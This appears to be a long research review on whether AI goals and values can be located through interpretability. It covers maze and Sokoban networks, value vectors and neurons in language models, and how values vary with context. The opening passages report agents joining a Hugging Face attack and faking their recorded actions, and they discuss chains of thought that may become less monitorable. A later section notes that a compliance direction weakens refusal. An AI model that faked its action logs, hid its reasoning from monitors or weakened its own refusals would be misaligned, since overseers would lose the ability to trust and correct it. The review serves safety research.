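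But monitoring detects a fault only after the model has acted, and it has to be fast. On 11 July 2026, the share of agents on the message board that had joined the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. METR's investigation began weeks later and took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 in computing credits. The people who build a monitor also need to know what it should look for. A monitor can easily flag stolen passwords, but an answer that flatters a user may look ordinary.

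Chains of thought can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. In the Hugging Face incident, agents went to great lengths to fake their recorded actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. As with probes, training against suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide it.

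This frankness may not last. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda says models know that someone is probably monitoring their chains of thought. The commenter who doubted that evidence from internals would convince people calls such monitoring a great method when it is available. But the commenter says their own research on controlling untrustworthy models has so far assumed that it isn't. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chains of thought had become less monitorable.

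If that continues, prompt experiments will become harder to design as well. Google DeepMind decided to clarify which instruction took priority after reading Gemini's reasoning, where the model kept returning to its unfinished maths problems. Without that reasoning, the researchers would have had to guess which part of the prompt to change.

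## Can an agent's goal be located? Evidence from game-playing networks

If chains of thought stop revealing what a model plans to do, researchers will have to look for its plans and goals in its activations. Game-playing networks are the easiest place to try this. They are many thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, their developers know exactly which reward they trained on, and anyone can see which object an agent is heading for. If researchers can't find a goal in these networks, they are unlikely to find one in a language model.

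### A mouse with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through randomly generated mazes. Other researchers had trained the network with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner therefore earned much the same reward, so training did not determine which of the two the network would learn.

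The mouse learned to seek both the cheese and the corner to some extent. Mini and colleagues placed cheese anywhere in the maze and examined about 5,000 cases in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them and often headed for the corner in the rest. Researchers call heading for the corner goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates competently but towards something its developers did not intend.

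Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path, although the mouse can't walk through walls. The mouse seems to be attracted to cheese that looks close in the picture, even when the path to it is long.

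In this network, the goal depended on the situation, which counts against a single internal objective. A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* had argued that if reinforcement learning tends to produce a search for one unified goal, it should show up in a setting as simple as random mazes.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze, so a researcher can view it as a picture. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that were active where the cheese was.

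To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers overwrote them with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information that affects the mouse's route.

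The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $n$ moves that lead straight there:

$$\bar p = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

In 13 × 13 mazes, the mouse's per-step probability of following the route to the target square averaged 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of walking a ten-step route without a wrong or wasted move, though it may still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so they infer that the network has other cheese-seeking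 circuits they did not find.

The researchers describe the maze network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". But their edits seem to change where the network registers cheese, not what it does about cheese. Similarly, holding a match under a thermostat's thermometer turns the heating off without changing the desired temperature. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. When the researchers subtracted the difference between activations with and without cheese, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were not there, but adding the same difference didn't make it seek cheese more.

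They also made a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version that extended further towards the top. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. So they could strengthen the unintended goal but not remove it. The 11 channels they had identified belonged to the intended goal.

### Probing for the target

Colognese and Jozdien used probes on networks of the same design, comparing one that seeks cheese, one that goes to the top-right corner, and one with random weights. Only the cheese-seeking network needs information about the cheese's location, so they predicted, correctly, that its middle and later layers would give the highest probe scores for that location.

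In a second experiment, Colognese and Jozdien added a red gem to the cheese-seeker's mazes. Probes could read the positions of the cheese and the mouse well in the middle and later layers, but they read the gem's position about as poorly as they did in the random network. Colognese and Jozdien suggested using this difference as a simple alarm, with an overseer shutting the network down if the probes read the gem's position better than the cheese's.

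These scores show only how easily a probe can read a position from a layer, not how much information the layer contains, as a reader pointed out in a correction about mutual information. Even the random network scored above chance, probably because its layers preserve much of the picture's layout. Training made the cheese's position easier to read in the later layers. This is still a useful clue, because information is more likely to stay accessible if later layers use it. But the gem was harder to read even from the original picture, so some of the difference between gem and cheese may have nothing to do with goals.

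The mouse's own position also scored well, even though it isn't the goal, because the network needs a starting point for the route. The probes identified the goal correctly only because the researchers had already decided which objects might be targets.

They had no such success with the corner-seeker. Probes could decode the position of the top right corner in all three networks, so probe scores did not distinguish the network that goes there. An agent may not need to represent a destination that never changes, since a habit of moving up and right would get it there. A language model's pursuit of approval could resemble corner-seeking more than cheese-seeking, because it might be a constant tendency, with no target that changes from case to case.

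### How a Sokoban network makes a plan

Navigating a maze takes little planning if the mouse is simply drawn to cheese, but Sokoban takes more. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, worked out much of how one network plays Sokoban.

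The network has about 1.3 million parameters. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off and 0.1 for every step. Nobody programmed it with a planning method. It runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps activations from one move to the next, which allows it to store a plan.

The team inspected all 96 of the network's channels, each of which is a grid laid over the level. In 59 of them, which the team calls path channels, activity on a square shows which way a box or the player will move from there. If a box will move down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Some channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different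 directions at different times.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 6. The box must be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. Weights that respond to boxes and targets in the picture first activate the "right" channel on square 1, where the box stands, and on square 5, beside the target. Small grids of weights called kernels then extend both ends of the plan. If $r_s$ is the channel's activity on square $s$, a simplified version of what they do is

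$$r_{s+1} \leftarrow r_{s+1} + w\,r_s \quad\text{(forward)}, \qquad r_{s-1} \leftarrow r_{s-1} + w\,r_s \quad\text{(backward)},$$

where $w$ is a positive weight. Squares 2 and 4 become active next, then square 3, and the two halves meet. Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another so that a path can turn a corner, usually only when it can't continue straight on.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The same kernels spread those negative values back along the path, erasing it so that another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other where the routes split, and the more active channel determines which route is kept.

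The researchers tested the erasing step on a level where a path growing from the target ran into a dead end. Normally, the negative value travelled back to the last junction and the network found the other branch. When they made the values at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall. Across a sample from 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure 85.1 per cent of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones.

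### How complete the explanation is

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the team deleted each channel's state from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current image. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels does not explain the gap, because doing it to a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

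The team also edited the channels to change the agent's next move. Edits to box-movement channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 82.5 per cent the group had achieved earlier with a probe. The test was lenient, since an edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative moves. Edits to agent-movement channels succeeded only 53.2 per cent of the time, partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

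The team also used the explanation to improve the network. Trained only on 10 × 10 levels, the network failed on long zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15 because activity faded as the path grew. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 × 25.

The team could not label 21 of the channels and doesn't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. But an automatic search found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, and most of those networks had the same competition between directions. This replicates the structure, though not the ablation figures, so the planning method is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

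### Where is the objective?

The group had looked for an objective before it understood the algorithm. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used a probe to read the network's forecast of its future reward almost perfectly. But they could not find separate scores for competing plans, and suspected that the probe only reflected the number of squares the agent still had to cross. Another probe predicted which target would receive the next box. Editing the activations to change this prediction changed the agent's action as intended only 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.3 per cent for a probe that read the directions of the boxes. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not choose between plans by comparing their values.

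In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues instead argue that the activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value function, because it scores each possible move from each square. Targets add to a move's score, obstacles reduce it, and the network selects the move with the higher score. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning, and say they have found both its planning process and its learned value function.

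But these scores leave out part of the reward. Every step loses the agent 0.1 points, so a proper value function would score a long route lower than a short one. To test whether the network did this, the team gave it two partly finished plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. The network chose the 13-square route when both plans had two squares left to fill in, but it chose the 7-square route when the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter had two.

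The network usually picks short routes because the two ends of a short path meet sooner, and the finished path then suppresses competing ones. This tendency comes from how fast the kernels extend a plan, and no stored quantity represents a penalty for each step. A researcher looking for a component that represents such a penalty would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that route length doesn't affect the network's choice.

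Target information is also spread out. Eight channels mostly mark where the targets are, but other weights read the targets directly from the picture to start paths, and signals from the targets also stop paths from growing too far. Ablating the 37 other channels, which include those eight, had a small effect, but this does not show that the network doesn't need target information, because the ablation let it read the targets from the picture again.

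Taufeeque and colleagues found the plan and several places where target information enters it, but no separate goal module. Whether that counts as finding the objective depends on the definition. The path channels contain a criterion for choosing moves, which the definition of an internal objective requires, but that criterion is also the plan, and part of it lies in the timing.

### What this means for retargeting

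Wentworth proposed finding a model's general-purpose search and giving it a new goal. The maze and Sokoban studies show that researchers can change where an agent goes, or which move it makes next, without retraining it, but neither shows that they can change what kind of thing it pursues. To make the Sokoban network push boxes into corners instead of onto targets, they would probably have to change the weights that start paths at targets and the signals that stop them there, and the network would still prefer short routes, whether or not they wanted it to.

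These networks may be an unfair test, since a network trained for one fixed goal has little need to store that goal separately. Another commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives* suggested training on a game that requires search but has changing objectives, such as chess with varying rules. A network given a new goal in every game might well develop a separate place to store it.

An overseer who can read an agent's plan may not need to know its goal. In the 2024 study, a probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened. With a real-world agent, that much warning could be enough to stop a harmful action, whatever the motive. Reading the plan would help less with an agent that has no harmful plan yet but would form one in another situation.

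Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) also raise a conceptual objection to the whole search in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether the mouse in such a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. You can always describe a goal more finely, and they conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property. The Sokoban work suggests a practical reply. "Put boxes on targets by short routes" and "take whichever route connects first" describe almost the same behaviour, but the team used their knowledge of the mechanism to find a case where they differ. A developer can use a discovery like that without settling what the network's goal really is.

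### Why language models may be harder

Activations in maze and Sokoban networks are arranged in grids that match the game, which is why researchers could spot by eye a channel that tracks the cheese in the maze. Activations in a language model have no such layout. Taufeeque and colleagues also warn that other kinds of network, including transformers, may learn a different planning method even for the same game.

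Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a similar task to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. The prompt described a grid in text, and the model had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified the contents of the squares with 39.1 per cent accuracy, while a small nonlinear network reached 75.7 per cent. The nonlinear probe marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, though its best guess was less than two squares off on average. Its overall accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent once the model had finished reasoning and was about to move.

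The blurred map does seem related to the moves the model chooses. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the grid decoded from the activations. But when Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the one just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to rewriting the prompt, so it reveals little about where the model uses the goal. The experiments found no single activation that redirected the model the way one redirected the mouse, but they were preliminary, and better-chosen interventions might work.

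The model's goal in this experiment came from its prompt. Prompts can give a language model thousands of different goals, so it must have some way of taking one on, and Wentworth's slot for a goal may be more plausible in a language model than in a network that only plays Sokoban. But developers can already change this kind of goal by changing the prompt. They are more worried about goals that persist regardless of the prompt.

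Arghal and colleagues found a harmless example of such a persistent pull. They put a key in grids that had no door to unlock, and the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one passed a key, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. They suspect the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Their patching experiments moved only the agent and the goal square, so they don't show where in the network the attraction to keys comes from.

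## Can values be located in language models?

Most researchers have looked for preferences, such as respect for tradition or a liking for power, that are more familiar than a pull towards keys. Several take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes ten basic values that people hold across cultures and arranges them in a circle. Benevolence is close to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and opposite achievement.

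### A direction for each value

The most detailed of these searches is *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. Han and colleagues asked whether a model that favours tradition without being told to does so in the same way as a model prompted to favour it. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values. They generated answers with an empty system prompt and with a prompt that told the model to prioritise a particular value. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. It agreed with human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time on 300 examples.

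The researchers then built a vector for each value in the same way as a persona vector, by taking the average activations for answers that express the value and subtracting the average for answers that don't. They call the vector "intrinsic" if the answers were generated without a value prompt and "prompted" if they were generated with one. Averaging over many answers cancels differences specific to individual prompts but keeps anything that regularly accompanies the value. In the paper's examples for achievement, the answer that expresses the value is a numbered list of career advice, and the other is a paragraph about self-worth. If that pattern is common, the vector will partly represent numbered lists.

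Han and colleagues steered models with these vectors, using the greatest strength that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by less than five points. They then gave the models Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble the people described.

They also tested what each vector does without the part it shares with the other. For the intrinsic vector, this means using

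$$v_{\text{int}\perp} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\; v_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The subtraction would leave nothing if the two vectors pointed the same way, and would change nothing if they had nothing in common. The table gives the average change in score for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, over ten values and five languages. All the vectors came from English text.

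| Vector added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Written answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap between the intrinsic and prompted vectors eliminates most of the intrinsic vector's effect on the questionnaire, but the prompted vector retains almost three-quarters of its effect. In written answers, both lose about half. The two ways of expressing a value therefore share some mechanisms, and prompting adds others.

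To find out what the prompt adds, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Most of the addition therefore can't be specific to a single value such as tradition or power. The researchers think it represents compliance with instructions. Adding it made the model better at following some instructions unrelated to values, such as marking gender correctly in a translation. It barely helped with strict formatting, which the model couldn't do well anyway.

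In a well-known 2024 result, Arditi and colleagues tied refusal to a single direction, but Han and colleagues found that adding their compliance direction also makes models answer requests they would normally refuse. They suspect the compliance direction works partly by weakening the refusal mechanism, so the two directions may not be independent. Even so, a researcher who has found one direction that controls a behaviour can't assume it is the only one.

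The difference between intrinsic and prompted values matters to a developer who wants to know what an assistant cares about. If the developer finds a strong direction for benevolence while the system prompt instructs the assistant to put users' interests first, some of what they have found may be obedience to the prompt. That part would be a poor guide to how the assistant treats users when the prompt is missing or different.

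### What the steering scores measure

Somewhat stronger steering with the intrinsic vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B's average questionnaire score from 2.92 to 5.35 out of 6. But questionnaires measure a model's self-descriptions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, 2025) compared several ways of measuring a model's values and found that the results correlated only weakly with the model's preferred actions.

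Han and colleagues' test on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that records unethical choices, is therefore more informative. The prompted vector for power increased power-seeking by 11.3 per cent and ethical violations by 12.3 per cent, relative to the unsteered model. The prompted vector for benevolence reduced them by 3.1 and 7.5 per cent. The intrinsic vectors had effects in the same directions. These changes are much smaller than those on the questionnaire, but Han and colleagues did not use games to build the vectors, so the vectors seem to affect choices as well as self-descriptions.

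The size of a steering effect is a poor measure of how strongly a model holds a value. In one of the paper's dilemmas, Emily, a team leader, must decide whether to ask Jake, who has problems at home, to work overtime before a deadline. Without steering, the model's response already included flexible hours and a later deadline, which left little room for improvement. Adding the benevolence vector produced an explicit recommendation not to ask him. More generally, the higher a model's initial score on a value, the less steering raised it, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. When the initial score is high, subtracting the vector would be a better test.

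There is better evidence that the vectors carry the meaning of the values. For each value, Han and colleagues computed the main direction that the intrinsic and prompted vectors share. When they plotted the ten shared directions in two dimensions, related values clustered roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts, although nobody had used the theory's circle to construct the directions. The match is good for his four broad groups of values and weaker, though still better than chance, for the ten separate values. However, a model could learn from ordinary text that tradition and conformity go together, and it would need that knowledge whether it had values or only discussed them.

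Prompted vectors mostly promote obvious words, such as "success" for achievement, while intrinsic vectors promote a wider range. A similar worry is therefore that steering a model towards achievement may partly just make it talk about achievement more, which an automated judge could easily mistake for a change in its values.

### From a direction to a list of neurons

Han and colleagues looked for individual MLP neurons that contribute to a value vector. Neuron $i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ is its fixed vector of output weights. The researchers projected each $w_i$ onto the plane that contains the intrinsic and prompted vectors, and kept the 15 per cent of neurons with the longest projections.

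They then sorted those neurons by angle. One axis of the plane follows what the two vectors share. The other is perpendicular to it, with one end pointing towards the intrinsic vector and the other towards the prompted vector. A neuron counts as shared, intrinsic-unique or prompted-unique if its projection lies within 30 degrees of the matching direction. The three sectors cover 180 of the plane's 360 degrees, so a neuron with a random direction would have an even chance of landing in one of them. Group membership is therefore weak evidence about any single neuron. The relative sizes of the groups are more informative, and shared neurons outnumbered each of the other groups at every threshold the researchers tried. The number of shared neurons ranged from 5,663 to 36,929.

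Multiplying the activations of shared neurons by seven raised Qwen2.5-7B's questionnaire score by an average of 1.44 points, compared with 0.86 for prompted-unique neurons and 0.39 for intrinsic-unique ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the activations gave a similar ranking with smaller gaps. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, amplifying any of the three groups raised the score slightly in English but lowered the average across the five languages. The method therefore doesn't work equally well across models and languages, and the intervention may disrupt the smallest model too much.

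An automated procedure that describes what a neuron responds to found a value-related meaning for only 5.0 to 8.7 per cent of the neurons on these lists, depending on the threshold. One reason may be that Han and colleagues selected neurons by their output weights alone. A neuron's contribution along a vector $v$ is $a_i (w_i \cdot v)$, where $w_i$ is its output weight vector and $a_i$ is its activation. A neuron with $w_i \cdot v = 0.5$ contributes nothing if it never fires, while one with $w_i \cdot v = 0.1$ and an activation of 20 contributes 2. The lists may therefore include neurons that could push the model towards a value but rarely do.

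### Neurons that fire for a value

Other researchers select neurons by when they fire. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, introduced a method called ValueLocate for Schwartz's four broad groups, such as openness to change and conservation. They used GPT-4o to write 15,000 questions about everyday situations, and paired them with descriptions of a person who holds a value or its opposite. For each neuron they computed

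$$\delta = p^+ - p^-,$$

where $p^+$ is the share of prompts with the value on which the neuron is active and $p^-$ is the share with its opposite. A neuron with $\delta$ of at least 3 per cent counts as supporting the value, and one at −3 per cent or below counts as opposing it. A neuron that fires on 53 per cent of the prompts about people who respect custom and 50 per cent of those about people who don't would make the list.

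To test the list, Su and colleagues multiplied the activations of supporting neurons by $1 + 2\delta$ and removed any positive activation from opposing ones. The second change is much stronger. A supporting neuron with a $\delta$ of 3 per cent becomes only 6 per cent more active, while an opposing neuron at −3 per cent is effectively switched off. Much of the effect may therefore come from silencing the opposing neurons.

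An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they reflected the value. ValueLocate beat three other ways of choosing neurons in most comparisons across four models. Those methods were fairly easy to beat because, as Su and colleagues acknowledge, they were not designed to find values. Su and colleagues also chose the 3 per cent threshold because it kept value scores high without damaging the text, so the list of neurons is partly a result of tuning.

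Another problem is that every prompt describes the value, so a neuron can qualify by responding to the wording of the description, whatever the model then does with it. Han and colleagues classify ValueLocate as a study of prompted values and contrast it with *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which doesn't use value prompts. If Han and colleagues are right about what prompts add, some of ValueLocate's neurons probably help the model follow instructions in general.

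Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, tested what happens when a model loses its value neurons. They studied 12 Chinese social values, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law, in four open models. For each value, they gave a model 6,000 stories in which someone faces a dilemma, together with two possible actions and an explanation of why one of them is right. They then measured how evenly each neuron's activity was divided among the 12 values, using entropy:

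$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{12} \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the share of the neuron's activity that belongs to value $k$. A neuron that fires for only one value has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally for all 12 has the maximum, about 2.48. Hu and colleagues kept the 1.5 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy for English text and the 2 per cent with the lowest entropy for Chinese.

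The researchers set the neurons for one value to zero and asked the model to choose between two actions in 200 new dilemmas per value. Support for the matching value usually fell, and usually by more than support for most other values. The standard for success was lenient, because they looked at the four largest effects among 12 values, and any given value has a one-in-three chance of being in the top four. Some values were also hard to separate. The neurons for justice overlapped heavily with those for the rule of law, and switching off one set affected support for the other value.

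This experiment bears more directly on an assistant's motives than a questionnaire does, because the model has to choose an action. It also shows that removing neurons can weaken a preference, whereas amplifying them shows only that they can strengthen it. But the stories about the rule of law are full of laws, courts and offences. A neuron that helps the model understand legal matters would have low entropy, and removing it could change the model's choice by making the story harder to follow. Hu and colleagues found that neurons selected with Chinese text had larger effects than those selected with English text, so the selection also depends on the language of the examples.

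### When "value" means expected success

The most dramatic result about "value neurons" concerns value in the reinforcement-learning sense, where the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the model will get it right if it continues from there. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a model's forecast of this probability. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already reported signs of a related learning process in Llama 3 70B.

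Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the chance of success from the activations in one layer. They then removed the inputs it weighted least, and the network predicted almost as well with fewer than 1 per cent of its inputs left. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, but these are single coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons like those in the other studies.

The forecasts are only moderately accurate before the model starts writing. The researchers measured how well each method ranks the questions the model will get right above those it will get wrong, where 0.5 is chance. The value coordinates averaged 0.67 over four models and two question sets. Question length alone scored 0.62, and in the smallest model it scored higher than the value coordinates on both sets. By the end of an answer, the coordinates mostly scored above 0.8.

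Xu and colleagues next took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, and set the top 1 per cent of coordinates (about 36 of 3,584) to zero in a single layer. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, dropped from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across the four layers they tested, and to 1.2 per cent in one of them. When they set random coordinates to zero instead, the average was 74.6 per cent.

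To test whether the damage was specific to reasoning, they zeroed the coordinates in one layer and compared the effects on reasoning tasks and factual recall tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

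Xu and colleagues suggest that the coordinates may be specifically related to reward, but answer length could also explain much of the difference between mathematics and factual recall. If the damage added a 0.2 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at every token, a 5-token factual answer would escape such mistakes 99 per cent of the time, but a 500-token mathematical solution would do so only 37 per cent of the time. Damage unrelated to reward would then severely impair mathematics and barely affect factual recall.

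Accuracy drops almost to zero when the coordinates are removed, which is a reason to doubt that they hold only a forecast of success. A student who loses all sense of how well an exam is going might give up too early or fail to check an answer, but could still do arithmetic. The coordinates probably carry other information that the model needs.

Xu and colleagues also raise the concern that some coordinates in a language model carry extremely large numbers, and setting those to zero can do harm whatever they represent. They ran extra controls in one layer, including one for these massive activations. The most harmful control lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. This makes the concern less serious, but they still list the overlap with large activations as an open problem. They also don't know whether a probe trained on different samples of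 the model's answers would select the same coordinates. In the body of the paper they call the interventions preliminary, which is more accurate than their claim in the conclusion that the experiments confirm a specific tie to reward.

Even if later work removes these doubts, the result won't reveal a model's values, because a forecast of success is useful to a system with almost any goal. The study found considerable overlap between the coordinates it identified in the Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, so the forecast probably doesn't come from training on reward alone. Researchers could train the same kind of probe on raters' scores and obtain a forecast of approval, but they would still have to show that the forecast influences what the assistant writes. Xu and colleagues have so far tested their method only on tasks with a clear reward signal.

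### Are values too distributed to find?

A common objection to searching for value circuits is that values are too distributed. An assistant's concern for its users might affect its answers about medicine, tax and poetry, so training could have adjusted almost every part of the network to produce it. This objection fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view of neural networks as complex systems. On this view, any small set of components captures only part of the value.

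Han and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Vectors from only the first, middle or last five tokens of an answer steered the model less well than vectors from the whole answer, and in Llama-3.1-8B most of them lowered the score they were meant to raise. Information about the value seems to be spread over the whole answer. But adding a single vector at a single layer was enough to change the answers, which would be hard to explain if the value had no compact form at all.

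A value can be compact in one description and distributed in another. Suppose a value corresponds to one direction in a space of 3,584 coordinates, with an equal weight of $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or about 0.017, on each. Setting 36 coordinates to zero would remove only 1 per cent of the direction's squared length, so a researcher who tested small groups of coordinates would conclude that the value has no specific location. A researcher who knew the direction could remove it completely with one subtraction.

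The number of neurons a study lists doesn't show how distributed a value is either. Han and colleagues kept the top 15 per cent, and Hu and colleagues kept the lowest 1.5 or 2 per cent. A fixed percentage of a large model always produces a long list, however many neurons the value depends on. A better measure would be to keep adding neurons until the group reproduces the whole effect. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement and needed about 200. Naseem warns that automated searches for circuits may miss distributed ones, so finding a small circuit would not prove that it was the whole mechanism.

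The evidence so far counts against the claim that values have no compact representation anywhere in a model, but the computation behind them could still be spread over thousands of components. That would undermine a search for value circuits, because a direction in the residual stream is only the sum of whatever those components write to it.

### Reading, influencing and computing

A researcher who reports having located a value might mean that they can read it at some place in the network, that changing the activations there affects behaviour, or that the network computes it there. One of these can be true without the others. Han and colleagues trained linear probes that detected expressed values with an F1 score of about 0.95 out of 1, but the probe's direction was not the best one for changing them. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along that direction raised the questionnaire score for intrinsic values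 by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 points when steering along the difference between average activations.

A location can also strongly affect a model's output without being where the computation happens. Cutting a telephone cable ends a conversation, even though the cable only carries the speech. The residual stream is more like the cable, so Han and colleagues' vectors and Xu and colleagues' coordinates could just carry information computed elsewhere. The MLP neurons are better candidates for the computation because they transform what they receive. To show that they compute a value, a researcher would have to explain what activates them and how their output changes the model's decision.

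That explanation also separates a circuit from a list of neurons. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues named 26 attention heads and showed how each group of heads uses the output of the one before. Han and colleagues found part of such a path, from neurons to a direction to the words it promotes. Xu and colleagues found a hint of a connection. Zeroing a fifth of the coordinates in earlier layers, ranked by their importance to the value probe, disrupted a later neuron that tracks unexpected progress and mistakes. Neither these two studies nor the studies of neurons that fire for a value follow the path from the facts of a situation to a choice.

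A researcher could write a second version of the dilemma about Emily and Jake in which Jake wants to leave early to watch a football match. In that version, the model should be more likely to choose asking him to work late. The researcher would then patch activations from one version into the other, find the components that carry information about Jake's reason, and trace how they affect the choice between asking him and leaving him alone. Limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" would make the effect as easy to score as in the choice between "Mary" and "John".

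The materials for this patching experiment already exist. Hu and colleagues' dilemmas each offer two possible actions, and neuron-level tracing works on models of about the size they used. It is harder to write a second version of each story that changes only how much the value is at stake. Replacing a family crisis with a football match also changes the topic, the tone and how serious the story sounds, so the patched components could be carrying any of these.

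## Do values change too much with context to have a circuit?

Sceptics argue that if a model's values shift with the topic, its role and the wording of the question, it has no stable value for a circuit to implement. For example, a model might advise Emily not to ask Jake to work late, but recommend the overtime when she asks it to draft a staffing memo. A researcher who had found the components that produced the first answer might know nothing about what produced the second.

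This argument needs values to shift a lot, and it also needs shifting values to be incompatible with a fixed mechanism.

### How much expressed values shift

The broadest evidence comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which sampled 700,000 real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement. Claude models then listed the values each answer expressed, counting any normative consideration that seemed to guide the response. This produced a catalogue of 3,307 values.

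Many of these values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude also echoed users' values, doing so in 20.1 per cent of the conversations where it supported those values but in only 1.2 per cent of those where it strongly resisted them. The frequency of "transparency" varied least between tasks, but its standard deviation was still 1.23 times its mean.

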